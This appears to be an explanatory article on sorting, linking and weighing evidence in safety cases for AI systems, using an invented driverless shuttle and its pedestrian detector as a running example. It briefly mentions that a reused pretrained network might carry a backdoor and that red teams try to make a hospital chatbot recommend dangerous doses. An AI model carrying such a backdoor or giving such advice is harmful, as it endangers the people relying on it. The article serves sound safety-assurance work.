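# Classifying and ranking evidence about the safety of AI systems

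## What evidence, objectives and criticality mean in a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. The people who build or run a hazardous system write one to show a regulator, and themselves, that they understand the risks and have them under control. The practice began in the British nuclear industry in 1965, in response to the Windscale fire of 1957, and spread to offshore oil and gas after the Piper Alpha explosion and to the railways after the King's Cross fire (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025, *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases*). With this practice, regulators stopped prescribing the means of safety in detail and instead set goals, leaving developers and operators to choose how to reach them.

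That freedom makes the inspector's job harder. An inspector with a rulebook can check whether a valve is the right type, but an inspector with a goal has to judge whether test results, analyses and logs show that the developer has met it. For AI systems, this material is extensive and varied. It includes records about training data, benchmark scores, mathematical proofs about parts of the software, reports from red teams (people who try to make the system misbehave) and logs from real-world use. Someone has to decide which of these support a safety claim, and how strongly.

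### Claims, argument and evidence

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) divides a safety case into claims, arguments and evidence. A claim is a true-or-false statement about the system that the safety case must support. The argument connects what the developer knows or assumes to the claim, and the evidence supplies the facts the argument relies on. No single test can show that "the aircraft control system is acceptably safe", so engineers split that claim into smaller ones about components, processes and operating conditions, until each is narrow enough for a test or an analysis to provide evidence about it.

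The following example and its figures are invented. A town runs a driverless shuttle at low speed between its railway station and its hospital. A camera feeds a pedestrian detector, a neural network trained on labelled street images. In version A of the shuttle, an independent braking system backs up the detector, and the detector's target is at most 1 missed pedestrian in 1,000 encounters. In version B, the detector has no backup, and its target is at most 1 in 100,000.

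Suppose the developer gives the assessor a test report showing that the detector classified 99.9% of 20,000 images correctly. The assessor can check the report's date and arithmetic, but cannot call it strong or weak evidence without knowing which claim it is meant to support. It may bear on the claim that the detector misses at most 1 pedestrian in 1,000, but it has no bearing on the claim that the brakes respond in time. The report supports a claim only once someone names that claim and explains why the result would make it more believable.

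Habli and colleagues warn that a safety case can decay into a bureaucratic paperwork exercise, a danger exposed by the review that followed the loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod over Afghanistan in 2006. They also accept critics' point that there is no robust evidence that safety cases work as a way of regulating, and that industries have adopted them largely because they look sensible. The existence of a safety case is therefore little reassurance, and any value it has lies in the links between its records and its claims.

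### What makes something evidence

*Towards a Coherent View of Evidence in Safety Assurance* (McCardel, Holloway and colleagues, 2023), a NASA memorandum by a group of philosophers and safety engineers, concludes that a thing X can be evidence only in relation to a statement Y, which can be true or false. For example, a rock on the floor beyond a broken window may be evidence that a rock broke the window. If the question is what scratched the floor, the same rock is evidence for a different statement. The memorandum recommends expressing X as a statement too ("there is a rock on the floor"), so that an appeal to evidence becomes a short argument with X as a premise and Y as the conclusion.

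The argument usually has other, unstated premises, which McCardel and colleagues call background beliefs. Two competent people can agree that the rock is there and still disagree about what it shows about the window, because one of them believes the rock was already there the day before.

The word "evidence" can mislead in three ways, according to the memorandum. Calling X evidence for Y suggests that X is true, that X is a good reason to believe Y, and that Y is probably true. Even careful writers do this. Lee and colleagues, for example, define evidence as an artefact that establishes facts "that can be trusted and lead directly to a claim", which assumes what an assessor has to find out. It is better to define an item of evidence neutrally, as a recorded result or fact that someone offers for or against a claim. Under this definition, an item can be false, irrelevant or weak and still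 be an item of evidence.

In place of the label McCardel and colleagues propose a procedure:

1. State X, the thing on offer, as a statement.
2. State Y, the conclusion.
3. Imagine a smart, well-informed opponent who accepts X and denies Y. Ask what else that person might believe, and write down each of your own beliefs that contradicts theirs.
4. Put it all into one argument and join premises to conclusion with a qualifier such as "likely" or "very likely", in proportion to the support.

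The qualifier matters because these arguments are not proofs. One could make the rock argument logically valid by adding the premise that whenever a rock lies beyond a broken window, was not there before, and nothing else nearby could have broken the glass, a rock broke it. But that premise is too strong, because someone may have carried away the object that actually broke the window. Adding it makes the doubt harder to see without removing it.

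The procedure seems more worthwhile for an aircraft than for a rock and a window. Suppose X is "the team has carried out a hazard assessment" and Y is "the team has identified and adequately described the aircraft's hazards". The imagined opponent objects that the team was inexperienced, that designers changed the aircraft afterwards, or that the crew will not react as the team assumed. The developer must answer each objection with a belief, for example that qualified people assessed the current specification. Because each belief is written down, others can ask for the record that supports it.

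McCardel and colleagues also advise doubting any precise figure for the strength of evidence. There is no exact way to choose which background beliefs belong in the argument. Even once those are fixed, people usually can't calculate the probability of the conclusion, because real hazards don't have known odds as a pack of cards does. The advice seems right about the whole step from X to Y. It has less force against figures within X, since a count of misses in a test is an observation. An assessor can use statistics to estimate how far luck might have moved that count, but not to find the probability that test images from June resemble a street in January.

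### Objectives and criticality

A developer does not choose claims from nothing. Standards and guidance supply objectives, and an objective is a condition that the developer must show to hold. SCSC (2022), the Safety Critical Systems Club, a professional network, published a list of them in *Safety Assurance Objectives for Autonomous Systems*. One requires the developer to define what acceptably safe behaviour is for the whole vehicle. Another requires the system to tolerate inputs unlike those in its training. The club expects users to provide evidence that they have satisfied each objective, or a reasoned case for treating it lightly. It also admits that its objectives rest more on theory than on practice and are not yet "proven through use". (A newer edition exists: SCSC's *Safety Assurance Objectives for Autonomous Systems V4* (2024).)

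Meeting an objective is itself only evidence. McCardel and colleagues give the example of DO-178C, the main guidance for aircraft software. If auditors find that a program meets its objectives, that is a reason to think the program does what the aircraft needs, provided that the auditors were competent and the objectives suit the software. McCardel and colleagues say that software built to DO-178C has an excellent safety record but still sometimes has defects.

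The work a developer must do to satisfy an objective depends on the item's criticality, which is how much harm its failure could contribute to. Engineers usually express criticality as a level.

In industrial equipment, the scale is the Safety Integrity Level (SIL) from the standard IEC 61508. The International Electrotechnical Commission's overview of the standard (IEC, 2022) explains that a SIL belongs to a safety function, such as "open this valve within 2 seconds when the pressure reaches 2.6 bar", and reflects how much the function must reduce a risk. SIL 1 covers a reduction by a factor of more than 10 and up to 100, and each further level multiplies both bounds by ten, up to SIL 4 at 10,000 to 100,000. If a function reduces the frequency of a fatal accident from about once in 10 years to once in 800 years, the factor is 80. That is SIL 1 by the IEC's table, though a note beside the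 example puts it in SIL 2.

In aviation, *System Design and Analysis* (2024), a circular from the US regulator, the FAA, classifies failures by the severity of their effects and sets an allowed probability for each class. According to Mobility Engineering's *Ensuring the Compliance of Avionics Software with DO-178C* (2017), DO-178C then assigns software a Design Assurance Level, from A for catastrophic failures to E for failures with no effect on safety. Rapita Systems, a vendor of testing tools, lists the levels in between and counts 71 objectives at level A and 26 at level D.

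| Class of failure | Effect on people other than the flight crew | Allowed probability per flight hour, in order of magnitude | Software level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths | 1 in 1,000,000,000 or less | A |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injury to a few | 1 in 10,000,000 or less | B |
| Major | Physical distress, possibly injuries | 1 in 100,000 or less | C |
| Minor | Discomfort | 1 in 1,000 or less | D |
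| No safety effect | Inconvenience | No requirement | E |

According to the FAA, a design that meets the probabilities provides "some, but not necessarily sufficient" evidence of compliance.

A component's criticality depends partly on the system around it. The IEC has engineers account for other risk-reduction measures before they set a SIL. Dstl's *Assurance of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Systems*, a 2021 guide from the British defence ministry's research laboratory, applies the same idea to AI: engineers may need less confidence in a learned component if they can place real confidence in a conventional monitor beside it. The two shuttles differ in this way. If the backup brake in version A saves 99 of every 100 pedestrians whom the detector misses, then 1 miss in 1,000 leaves 1 person in 100,000 unprotected, which matches the target for version B. This calculation holds only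 if the brake does not fail on the same occasions as the detector, so it would not hold for a brake that relied on the detector's camera.

### Why learned components upset older practice

Engineers once found design errors in simple systems by testing them exhaustively. The FAA observes that this may be impossible for complex systems, because no one can determine all their states, or impractical, because it would take too many tests. Aviation therefore adopted development assurance, which is planned, systematic work to find and correct errors in requirements, design and implementation, with more rigour where a failure would do more harm. In conventional software, much of this work consists of tracing each requirement to a piece of design and then to particular lines of code, which a reviewer can read to see what the program will do.

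That trace is not possible for a neural network. Its engineers write the training program, but its behaviour comes from the data, and training produces numerical weights in which a reviewer will find no line about pedestrians. Dstl says that training data partly expresses requirements by example, as in "pictures like this should be classified as cats". If the shuttle's training images contain few people in wheelchairs, the unwritten requirement to detect them is only weakly expressed, and no document shows the gap. Specification was already a major weakness in ordinary control systems. The IEC cites a study of 34 incidents, mostly of interest to chemical plants and machinery, which traced 44% of the primary causes to specification. The sample is small, but the result is a reason for concern about components that are specified largely through example images.

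The problem is worse for general-purpose models. Lee and colleagues point out that developers train these models on a low-level goal, such as predicting the next piece of text, and discover afterwards what they can do. A company that builds on another firm's model may also find that the model has changed without notice, so its earlier test results are for a system no longer in use.

The older practice still has value. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that traditional safety cases already dealt with probabilities, human operators and drift in use, and Habli and colleagues maintain that hazard analysis and attention to context remain necessary. Regulators are adding to the old rules more than replacing them. EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, has proposed detailed specifications on the trustworthiness of AI in aviation, and the latest issue of its AI concept paper extends its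 technical guidance to reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards. But because the trace from requirement to code is weaker, safety cases now depend more on test results and on what people take those results to support.

### One accuracy figure, two readings

In the hypothetical test report described earlier, the detector scored 99.9% on 20,000 images. Half the images show a pedestrian, each from a separate encounter, and half show an empty path. The developer takes the score as proof that the detector meets the target for version A. The assessor disagrees, though both have done the arithmetic correctly.

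Their first difference is about what accuracy measures. The detector made 20 errors. If all 20 were false alarms, it missed nobody in 10,000 encounters. If all 20 were misses, it missed 2 pedestrians in every 1,000, twice the limit. Accuracy is 99.9% either way, which is why Dstl tells assessors to look at each type of error separately. The developer finds 14 false alarms and 6 misses in the log. That is 0.6 misses per 1,000 encounters, which is within version A's limit of 1 in 1,000 but sixty times version B's limit of 1 in 100,000. The same record therefore supports the claim about version A and counts heavily against the matching claim about version B.

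The assessor is still not satisfied about version A. Dstl warns that a score on a test set gives confidence in performance on that data, which may not carry over to the data that arrives in use. Written out by the NASA procedure, the developer's argument looks like this:

- X: The detector missed 6 of 10,000 pedestrians in the test.
- Background belief 1: The test encounters resemble those on the shuttle's route, after dark and in rain included.
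- Background belief 2: The people who labelled the images labelled them correctly.
- Background belief 3: No test image, or near copy of one, was among the training images.
- Background belief 4: The test used the same camera and computer as the shuttle.
- Therefore, likely, Y: The detector misses at most 1 pedestrian in 1,000 encounters on the route.

The assessor doubts the first belief because nearly all the images date from summer afternoons. The developer replies that the test used one image per encounter, while the real camera takes many as the shuttle approaches, so one missed frame need not mean a missed person. That is a fair point, but perhaps weaker than it sounds, since the system may well miss the person in all ten frames if each shows the same dark coat against the same dark hedge. A set of winter evening recordings could settle most of this disagreement, but more argument about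 the 99.9% figure could not.

An assessor first sorts the items of evidence into classes, which are groups such as tests, proofs or field records that support claims in the same way. The assessor then links each item to an objective, ranks the classes from weaker to stronger, and weighs each item against its claim. How much evidence is enough depends on criticality, and engineers call this adjustment tailoring. Finally, the assessor combines the items into a judgement and records the reasons so that someone else can check them.

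## Sorting evidence into classes

Developers give assessors reports, logs, spreadsheets and minutes, often in the order people wrote them. An assessor can sort these items by the method that produced them, by whether they concern the system or the work of building it, and by the stage of development they come from. Most items can be sorted in all three ways, but some only in one or two. For example, the invented shuttle's results on 20,000 images come from a test, concern the detector itself and belong to the verification stage.

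Sorting by method matters most for judging quality, because tests, proofs and expert opinions go wrong in different ways and need different checks. Sorting by subject keeps the assessor from mistaking careful work for a good result. Sorting by stage mainly helps the assessor notice missing evidence. For example, a folder with nothing from data collection is incomplete, however many test reports it holds.

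### Seven families of method

Britain's Ministry of Defence (MOD) allows a safety case to contain factual, historical, analytical, test and judgmental information. The guidance on air traffic software in the Civil Aviation Authority's *Air Traffic Services Safety Requirements* (2019) covers three sources of evidence: testing, experience in service and analysis. Lee and colleagues sort evidence about AI into seven families.

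*Empirical* evidence is what people observe when they run the system or watch others use it. It includes functional tests, stress tests, red-team attacks and user studies. An example is a red team's record of every attempt it made to get a hospital's chatbot to recommend dangerous doses. The assessor asks whether the test data are representative, whether someone else could repeat the procedure, and whether the tests cover the conditions of use.

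*Comparative* evidence compares the system with a reference, such as an earlier version or a human doing the same task. For example, a study might find, at 95% confidence, that a classifier makes no more errors than people do. The reference has to be fair, both have to be tested on the same tasks, and the difference has to be larger than chance would explain. Lee and colleagues found that published safety cases often include a "no worse than the baseline" argument but no information on whether anyone had ever assured the baseline.

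*Risk-based* evidence, which they also call model-based, comes from calculation. An analyst models how harm could occur and estimates its probability, perhaps with a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeats a calculation many times with randomly drawn inputs. One example is an estimate of how often a wrong dose from the chatbot would get past a nurse. A reviewer can check whether the analyst has stated the assumptions, whether observed data support the inputs, and how much the estimate changes when an input changes.

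*Expert-derived* evidence is structured professional judgement, used where tests and models are not enough. It includes reviews, tabletop exercises, forecasts and Delphi studies, in which experts answer in rounds and revise their views after seeing the group's replies. An assessor looks for a range of expertise, reasoning that others can follow, and an honest record of disagreement.

*Formal* evidence is a mathematical proof, produced by a person or a tool, that a stated property holds, for example that an access-control program never lets the chatbot alter a patient's record. The proof must be sound and any tool used must be trustworthy. The mathematical model must also match the software that the hospital has installed, since even a flawless proof about last year's version provides little evidence about this year's.

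*Operational* evidence comes from real use and includes logs, reports of performance drift, monitoring dashboards, audit trails and approval records. The assessor checks that each record is recent, authentic and traceable to a version of the system.

*Mechanistic* evidence explains behaviour by what happens inside the model. One kind is an attribution map, which marks the parts of an input that most influenced the output. Lee and colleagues give only the general checks for it that they apply to all evidence: independence, coverage, recency, reproducibility and representativeness. A sensible extra check would be to alter the feature that the explanation identifies and see whether the output changes.

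The families overlap, as Lee and colleagues intend. For instance, they list proofs about subsystems under both formal and mechanistic evidence. Researchers use some families much more than others. Of the 112 studies in the review, about 40 explicitly used empirical evidence and 6 used mechanistic evidence. At most a tenth linked their claims to monitoring after release.

### Direct and process evidence

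Direct evidence is about the behaviour or properties of the system. Process evidence is about who developed the system, how they did it and what checks they made. In the invented shuttle example, 6 misses in 10,000 encounters is direct evidence, and a record that the labellers had two days' training is process evidence.

British air traffic guidance makes a similar distinction. The Civil Aviation Authority separates direct evidence from "backing" evidence and expects the argument for any claim to combine the two, though developers may propose another method. Direct evidence from testing consists of the test specifications, the criteria, the results, and an analysis of the results and any faults found. Backing evidence gives reasons to trust the direct evidence, namely that the tools had been checked, that people independent of the design ran the tests, and that the tests represent the demands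 the system will face in service. For field experience, the developer has to show that the software, hardware and environment match those of the proposed use, and that users' defect reports were handled reliably.

"Process" describes what an item of evidence is about, while "backing" describes its role in an argument, so the two classes overlap but are not identical. The independence of the testers is both process and backing evidence. The resemblance between the test encounters and the shuttle's route is backing evidence because it supports the test result, but it is not process evidence because it concerns a street rather than how anyone built the detector.

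The defence ministry's own standard, UK Defence Standardization's *DEF STAN 00-56 (PART 1)/4* (2007), does not define direct or process evidence. It requires contractors to provide objective evidence where possible, and to provide diverse evidence so that an error in one item does not undermine the whole safety argument. The standard therefore gives a reason to want more than one class of evidence, but the air traffic guidance is the better source for the distinction between direct and process evidence.

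Software developers have relied heavily on process evidence. According to *Software Safety Arguments*, by Weaver, McDermid and Kelly, most standards prescribe processes for each level of integrity, and developers show that software is fit for use mainly by appealing to the standard, with support from evidence such as test results. But a team can follow every prescribed step and still produce a detector that misses people in dark coats.

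Direct evidence isn't enough on its own either. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) cites work by Krause and colleagues in which the same model's errors fell by 30% when retinal specialists settled the labels by adjudication instead of a majority vote of three. An error count therefore depends partly on the labels, and an assessor can't interpret it without knowing something about how they were produced.

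The class of evidence an assessor needs depends on the claim. Hawkins and Kelly, in *A Structured Approach to Selecting and Justifying Software Safety Evidence*, also judge whether evidence is sufficient by the claim it supports. The labellers' training record is minor evidence that the detector misses at most 1 pedestrian in 1,000, but it may be some of the main evidence that the labels are correct.

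### What each stage of development yields

AMLAS, developed at the University of York, is a six-stage method for building a safety case for a machine-learning component during its development. Hawkins and colleagues name the artefacts that the stages use and produce. In the table below, the middle column lists the artefacts that describe something, set a condition or are themselves being examined, and the right-hand column lists those that record a finding.

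| Stage | Descriptions, requirements, data and models | Findings |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | System safety requirements; descriptions of the system, its environment and the component; safety requirements allocated to the component | None |
| 2. Requirements | Safety requirements for the model | Results of validating those requirements, by expert review or simulation |
| 3. Data management | Data requirements and a report justifying them; development, internal test and verification data | Log of how the team generated the data; results of validating the data |
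| 4. Model learning | Trained model | Results of the team's internal tests |
| 5. Verification | Requirements and data from earlier stages | Results on inputs absent from the training data |
| 6. Deployment | Component integrated into the system | Results of integration tests |

Each stage also ends with a written argument that ties its artefacts to a claim.

The middle column is necessary, but nothing in it shows that a requirement holds. For example, Hawkins and colleagues describe a component that must identify any person in a defined area with an accuracy of at least 0.93. That figure is a target, so finding it in the folder does not show that the component achieves it.

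Checks at the data stage can expose faults that later stages miss. Hawkins and colleagues want data requirements to cover relevance, completeness, accuracy and balance. They illustrate balance with a DeepMind model for detecting acute kidney failure, for which 93.6% of the training data came from men. Counting patients by sex would reveal this imbalance, but a high test score would hide it if the test patients came from the same records.

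An assessor should record both the stage at which evidence was produced and the method used, because one stage can yield both empirical and formal evidence. For example, the University of York's *2.3.3 Verification of the learned model* allows developers to produce evidence by testing or by static analysis. Testing runs the model on data that developers must keep separate from the learning data, and gives empirical evidence. Static analysis examines the model without running it, and gives formal evidence.

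AMLAS is limited in scope. Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) say in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* that they are mainly concerned with traditional components such as image classifiers, not large language models. Sorting evidence by stage still makes sense for a language model, but a company that buys access to another firm's model may have no evidence from stages 3 and 4.

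AMLAS starts from activities and lists what they produce, whereas *Generating the Evidence Necessary to Support Machine Learning Safety Claims* (Allsopp, McCloskey and colleagues, 2020) starts from what could go wrong. It models the development life cycle as artefacts, the information that flows between them, and the transformations that turn one into another, and uses this model to look systematically for places where a hazardous error could enter. It proposes product, process and goal-based control measures to reduce and manage those errors, and discusses how practical it would be to apply them and collect the resulting evidence.

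The invented shuttle can illustrate the three terms, on a plain reading of them. One transformation turns a raw image into a labelled one, and a labeller may overlook a wheelchair half hidden by a hedge. A product measure would be to recheck a sample of the finished labels. A process measure would be to have two people label every image under a written rule. A goal-based measure would set a limit on wrong labels and let the team choose how to show it had met that limit. All three address the same error, but the recheck produces a count of wrong labels, while the two-person rule produces only a record that people followed it.

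### Recording an item before classing it

Sorting goes faster, and other people can check it, if the assessor first writes down six facts about each item.

1. The claim it bears on, and whether the item counts for or against it. The Civil Aviation Authority treats a test that fails to show that a requirement is met as evidence that the software is not safe to enter service, unless the developer can justify an exception.
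2. The method: what someone actually did to get the result.
3. The system version. The same regulator wants all the evidence to come from a known executable version of the software and a known range of configuration data. For a general-purpose model the entry should include the safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of Pre-Deployment Frontier AI Safety Evaluations* separates evaluations of what a model can do before its developers add guardrails from evaluations made afterwards. The same prompts can serve in both, but the answers bear on different claims.
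4. The data source: which dataset, where it came from, and whether any of it went into training.
5. The producer, and whether that person or team also designed the system.
6. The date of the work, and the date of the data if it is different.

The record for the shuttle's image test might list the result as supporting the claim that the detector misses at most 1 pedestrian in 1,000 encounters on the route. It would describe the evidence as a test of detector version 2.3 on labelled images, covering 10,000 encounters filmed between June and August and separate from the training set. It would also name the developer's own test team as the producer and give the date as September. The evidence has two weaknesses, since the images come from only one season and the developer tested its own detector.

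Some entries will stay blank because nobody knows the answer. An assessor should ask about them rather than guess from the look of the document. The record also changes after a failure. The University of York's *2.3 Implementing requirements using ML* sends developers back to data management or model learning when a formal property does not hold. The repaired model is a new version, and the old test results do not automatically apply to it.

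### Ten items from the shuttle

Every item in this table is invented. The family follows from the method in the record, and the stages are those of AMLAS.

| Item | Claim it bears on | Family | Direct or process | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image test: 6 misses in 10,000 encounters | The detector misses at most 1 pedestrian in 1,000 | Empirical | Direct | Verification |
| Old and new detectors run on the same 2,000 recorded encounters | The new detector misses no more people than the old one | Comparative | Direct | Verification |
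| Simulation with the real detector, computer-drawn streets and an assumed failure rate for the backup brake | Detector and brake together leave at most 1 person in 100,000 unprotected | Empirical and risk-based | Direct | Deployment |
| Log of a four-week trial on the route with a safety driver | The detector does as well on the route as in the image test | Empirical and operational | Direct | Deployment |
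| Proof about the braking program | The program orders a stop whenever the detector reports a person within 12 metres | Formal | Direct | Outside AMLAS: conventional software |
| Maps of the pixels that most influenced 200 detections | The detector responds to people, not to crossing stripes | Mechanistic | Direct | Verification |
| Three road engineers' estimate of how often people step out from behind parked buses | The test encounters resemble those on the route | Expert-derived | Neither: it concerns the street | Scoping |
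| Review of 500 labels by two senior labellers, who dispute 4 | The labels in the test are correct | Expert-derived | Process | Data management |
| Log of when, where and in what weather the team filmed | The test encounters resemble those on the route | No good fit; operational is nearest | Process | Data management |
| Plan to film on winter evenings | None yet | None yet | Process, and only as a sign of intent | Data management |

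The simulation fits two families because it combines observations of the detector's misses on simulated streets with an assumption about the brake's failure rate. The assessor has to ask whether the simulated streets represent the real one and how much the simulation's result would change if the brake failed twice as often. The trial is a test, because the developer chose the hours and put a safety driver aboard, but it is also a record of a real vehicle in real traffic, so it fits two families as well. The assessor applies both sets of checks and enters the item once.

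Two rows do not fit the classes well. The engineers' estimate is about neither the detector nor its development, so the division into direct and process evidence does not cover everything. The filming log is hard to place because the seven families have little room for development records. It fits best under operational evidence, where Lee and colleagues put audit trails and approvals. The log is still important because it shows that nearly all the filming took place on summer afternoons, which counts against the claim in its row.

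### How sorting goes wrong

The most common shortcut, classing a document by its title, can make a claim look better supported than it is. Suppose the shuttle's folder also contains a "Detector Validation Report" whose writer never ran the detector. She assumed that it misses 1 pedestrian in 1,000 and multiplied that rate by the expected number of encounters to estimate the number of accidents a year. This is a risk calculation and may be a good one, but it can't support the claim about the miss rate because it assumes that rate. An assessor who filed it with the image test would think that two items supported the claim when only one did. Filling in the record's "method" entry from the body of the report prevents this mistake.

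Plans cause a similar mistake, because a test specification with a version number, three signatures and a table of thresholds looks very much like a test report. One way to tell them apart is to ask whether the work could have turned out badly, as the image test would have if it had found 60 misses. The plan to film on winter evenings could not have turned out badly in this sense, because it tested nothing. Plans are useful as process evidence, since a pass mark dated before the test is harder for anyone to lower after seeing the score. But a plan lacks the results and analysis that are on the Civil Aviation Authority's list for credible test evidence.

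The last mistake is to count one dataset as several pieces of evidence. Suppose the developer submits the image test, a "robustness study" that reran the detector on the same images after software had darkened them, and a slide deck that breaks down the original results by pedestrians' age. The three documents have different writers, but they all use the same 10,000 encounters and labels. If the labellers overlooked people in wheelchairs, that error affects all three.

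The Civil Aviation Authority lets developers offer different sources of evidence for the same attribute if they can show that the sources are independent or together meet the acceptance criteria. The shuttle's three documents are not independent. The darkened images test a new condition but add no new pedestrians. Assessors can decide how much weight to give such overlapping items later, when they combine the evidence. At the sorting stage, they need only order the records by data source, which puts all three documents in one group.

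## Linking each item to a safety objective

After sorting the shuttle's ten invented items, the assessor has to link each one to a stated safety objective before ranking them, because an item has value only for a stated objective. The mathematical proof, for example, is probably the best item for an objective about the braking program, but it has no value for an objective about the training images, for which the filming log is quite useful.

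An item can also support one objective and count against another. The filming log supports an objective that requires documented data collection, but its run of summer afternoons counts against one that requires images from every condition on the route.

### Objectives at three levels

The Safety Critical Systems Club (2022) groups its objectives for autonomous systems by the part of the system they concern:

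- The computation level covers the trained algorithm and the software and hardware that run it. It has 19 objectives, on data, performance, choice of algorithm, software and hardware. Most of the work here prevents faults.
- The architecture level covers the way engineers build the computation into a larger system, for instance with health checks on its sensors. Its 11 objectives concern tolerating faults, providing information and controlling later changes.
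- The platform level covers the whole vehicle: what it should and should not do, the people and things it meets, and its environment.

In the shuttle, the detector belongs to the computation level, its links to the backup brake and any monitor belong to the architecture level, and the vehicle belongs to the platform level. Each objective has a code. For example, COM1-3 is the third objective under the first heading at the computation level. The club discusses each objective and suggests ways to meet it, but developers may choose other ways. The club leaves general engineering to existing standards, so a safety case needs more than these objectives.

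The codes and wording below come from version 3 of the objectives (SCSC-153B). The Safety Critical Systems Club's *Safety of AI / Autonomous Systems Working Group* still lists this version on its web page as its published guidance. Readers using the 2024 edition should check the codes and wording against that edition.

### COM1-3: the data capture the required behaviour

Training data express the detector's requirements only by example, so under COM1-3 the developer argues that a particular dataset suits a particular behaviour. Images good enough for learning road signs are useless for learning human emotions, however carefully they were collected.

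An analysis of the dataset, checked by people who know the task, would do much to satisfy the objective. The Safety Critical Systems Club suggests plotting how each feature varies, picking out typical and unusual samples, and searching for rare subclasses. For the shuttle, the team could count training images by light, weather and type of pedestrian, and ask hospital staff whether the counts reflect the people who use the path. The match need not be exact, because a system for British road signs may become more robust if it is also trained on foreign ones. If the developer started from a network that another firm had trained, the argument has to cover that network too, including the chance that it contains a backdoor (hidden misbehaviour that appears only in very specific circumstances).

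Of the ten items, only the filming log bears directly on COM1-3, because it also covers the training footage, and it counts against the objective. A version history can show that nobody tampered with the data, but that belongs under COM1-1, on acquiring and controlling data. In the review of 500 labels, the two senior labellers checked test images, so their result is not evidence about the labels the detector learned from. A high test score doesn't help much if the test images have the same omissions as the training set.

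### COM2-5: the tests cover enough

In conventional software, engineers can measure what share of a program's branches their tests have exercised. COM2-5 calls for comparable evidence that a learned algorithm has been tested enough. The club wants developers to consider coverage of both the inputs and the algorithm's internals.

For inputs, one option is to list the conditions that describe a scene and test combinations of them. Suppose the shuttle's team distinguishes three kinds of light (day, dusk and dark), two of weather (dry and wet) and four of place (open path, crossing, bus stop and hedge). That makes 3 × 2 × 4 = 24 combinations. All 10,000 test encounters took place in daylight, so 16 combinations have no images. If filming all 24 costs too much, the team could film 12 well-chosen combinations that include every pair of conditions at least once. The other 12, which might include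 a person beside a hedge on a wet night, would go untested.

Engineers can also record which artificial neurons inside the system the tests activate, especially in combination. The resulting percentage resembles branch coverage, but the club warns that they are not equivalent. A test set drawn only from summer afternoons might activate nearly every neuron without including any dark conditions.

A large test can also have poor coverage. The ten thousand encounters reduce the effect of luck on the measured miss rate, but they fill none of the 16 gaps. The "robustness study" on darkened copies of the images might fill some, if the developer shows that darkened photographs resemble what the camera records at night. That kind of validation is a separate objective, COM2-6, whenever a test environment includes a representation of the real world.

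The club also recommends testing with images that definitely contain no pedestrian. The 10,000 images of empty paths meet this recommendation, though images of a coat hanging on a fence would be a harder test.

The University of York likewise judges test data by coverage and wants evidence about every defined operating scenario, so someone has to define the scenarios first. The road engineers' estimate about parked buses is a reason to include bus stops among them. The image test and the four-week trial provide some of this coverage, and the filming log shows where it is missing.

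### ARC1-2: the system tolerates unfamiliar inputs

The full wording is "Operational inputs inconsistent with training inputs are tolerated", and meeting it involves both noticing such an input and responding safely.

The simplest detector of unfamiliar inputs stores the lowest and highest value of each feature in the development data and flags anything outside that range. It can miss unusual combinations of values that are each within range. In a dataset of iris flowers, for example, a petal as short as the shortest and as wide as the widest would pass both checks, though no such iris exists. Engineers can instead measure the distance to the nearest known sample, train a second classifier to recognise unfamiliar inputs, or run several separately trained models and treat high uncertainty as a warning. Whichever method they choose, they have to show that it raises few enough false alarms and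 misses few enough unfamiliar inputs.

Once the system has flagged an input, it can reuse the last good value, take a value from another sensor, or ignore the algorithm and hand control to conventional software that is slow but safe. Reusing the last good value seems a poor choice for a pedestrian detector, because that value may have been that no pedestrian was present.

A comparison of whole datasets can show that their mixes of inputs differ without showing that any single input is unfamiliar. Suppose wheelchair users are 2% of pedestrians on the street, but the developer deliberately made them 20% of those in the training set. The mixes would differ, but a wheelchair on the path would be familiar to the detector. A statistical report on the difference would therefore provide little evidence about ARC1-2.

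The detector's confidence score is also weak evidence, because neural networks can assign high confidence to wrong outputs. The backup brake in version A addresses a related objective, ARC1-5, on tolerating incorrect outputs. It may stop for a person the detector misses, but it does not detect that the input was unusual. A developer might reasonably argue that the brake justifies a lighter treatment of ARC1-2.

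None of the ten items satisfies ARC1-2. The developer would need to run a new trial with scenes absent from the shuttle's data, such as snow or a carnival procession, and record how often the monitor raised an alarm, what the shuttle did next, and how many false alarms occurred on ordinary days.

### A matrix of items and objectives

The assessor can show all the links in a grid, with the safety objectives across the top and the items of evidence down the side. It is better to write in the objectives first, because someone who starts with the evidence tends to find a use for all of it. For each cell, the assessor asks whether a different result for that item would have changed a sensible person's view of that objective. If so, the assessor marks the cell and adds a sentence explaining why, so that others can dispute it.

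In the table below, + means the item supports the objective, (+) means it supports the objective only partly or indirectly, and − means it counts against the objective. The items and marks are invented, and the columns are a selection from the club's list.

| Item | COM1-1 Data control | COM1-3 Data fit the task | COM2-3 Performance measured | COM2-5 Test coverage | COM3-3 Behaviour explainable | ARC1-2 Unfamiliar inputs | ARC1-5 Wrong outputs | PLT1-2 Safe behaviour defined |
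|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image test | | | + | (+) | | | | |
| Old and new detectors compared | | | (+) | | | | | |
| Simulation with backup brake | | | | | | | (+) | |
| Four-week trial | | | + | (+) | | | | |
| Proof about braking program | | | | | | | | |
| Maps of 200 detections | | | | | (+) | | | |
| Road engineers' estimate | | | | (+) | | | | |
| Review of 500 labels | + | | (+) | | | | | |
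| Filming log | + | − | | − | | | | |
| Plan to film in winter | | | | | | | | |

Empty columns are gaps, and they may need different remedies. The developer and the town may well have agreed what safe behaviour is (PLT1-2) but left the document out of the folder. Filling the ARC1-2 column probably means building and testing a monitor. The COM1-3 column has an entry, but its only mark is a minus, so the developer needs different data or a good argument that summer images are enough.

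Reading along the rows shows which items the safety case relies on too heavily. The filming log has marks in three columns, so if the crew filled it in from memory at the end of the month, three judgements need to be reviewed. The log is worth comparing with the timestamps in the image files. The performance column already has four marks, so another daylight test would strengthen the safety case less than a first item under ARC1-2.

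Two rows are blank. The winter filming plan has no result yet, so it doesn't support any objective. The proof has a result, but no column fits it because the braking program is conventional software, which the club leaves to other standards. The assessor should add an objective from one of those standards before setting the proof aside.

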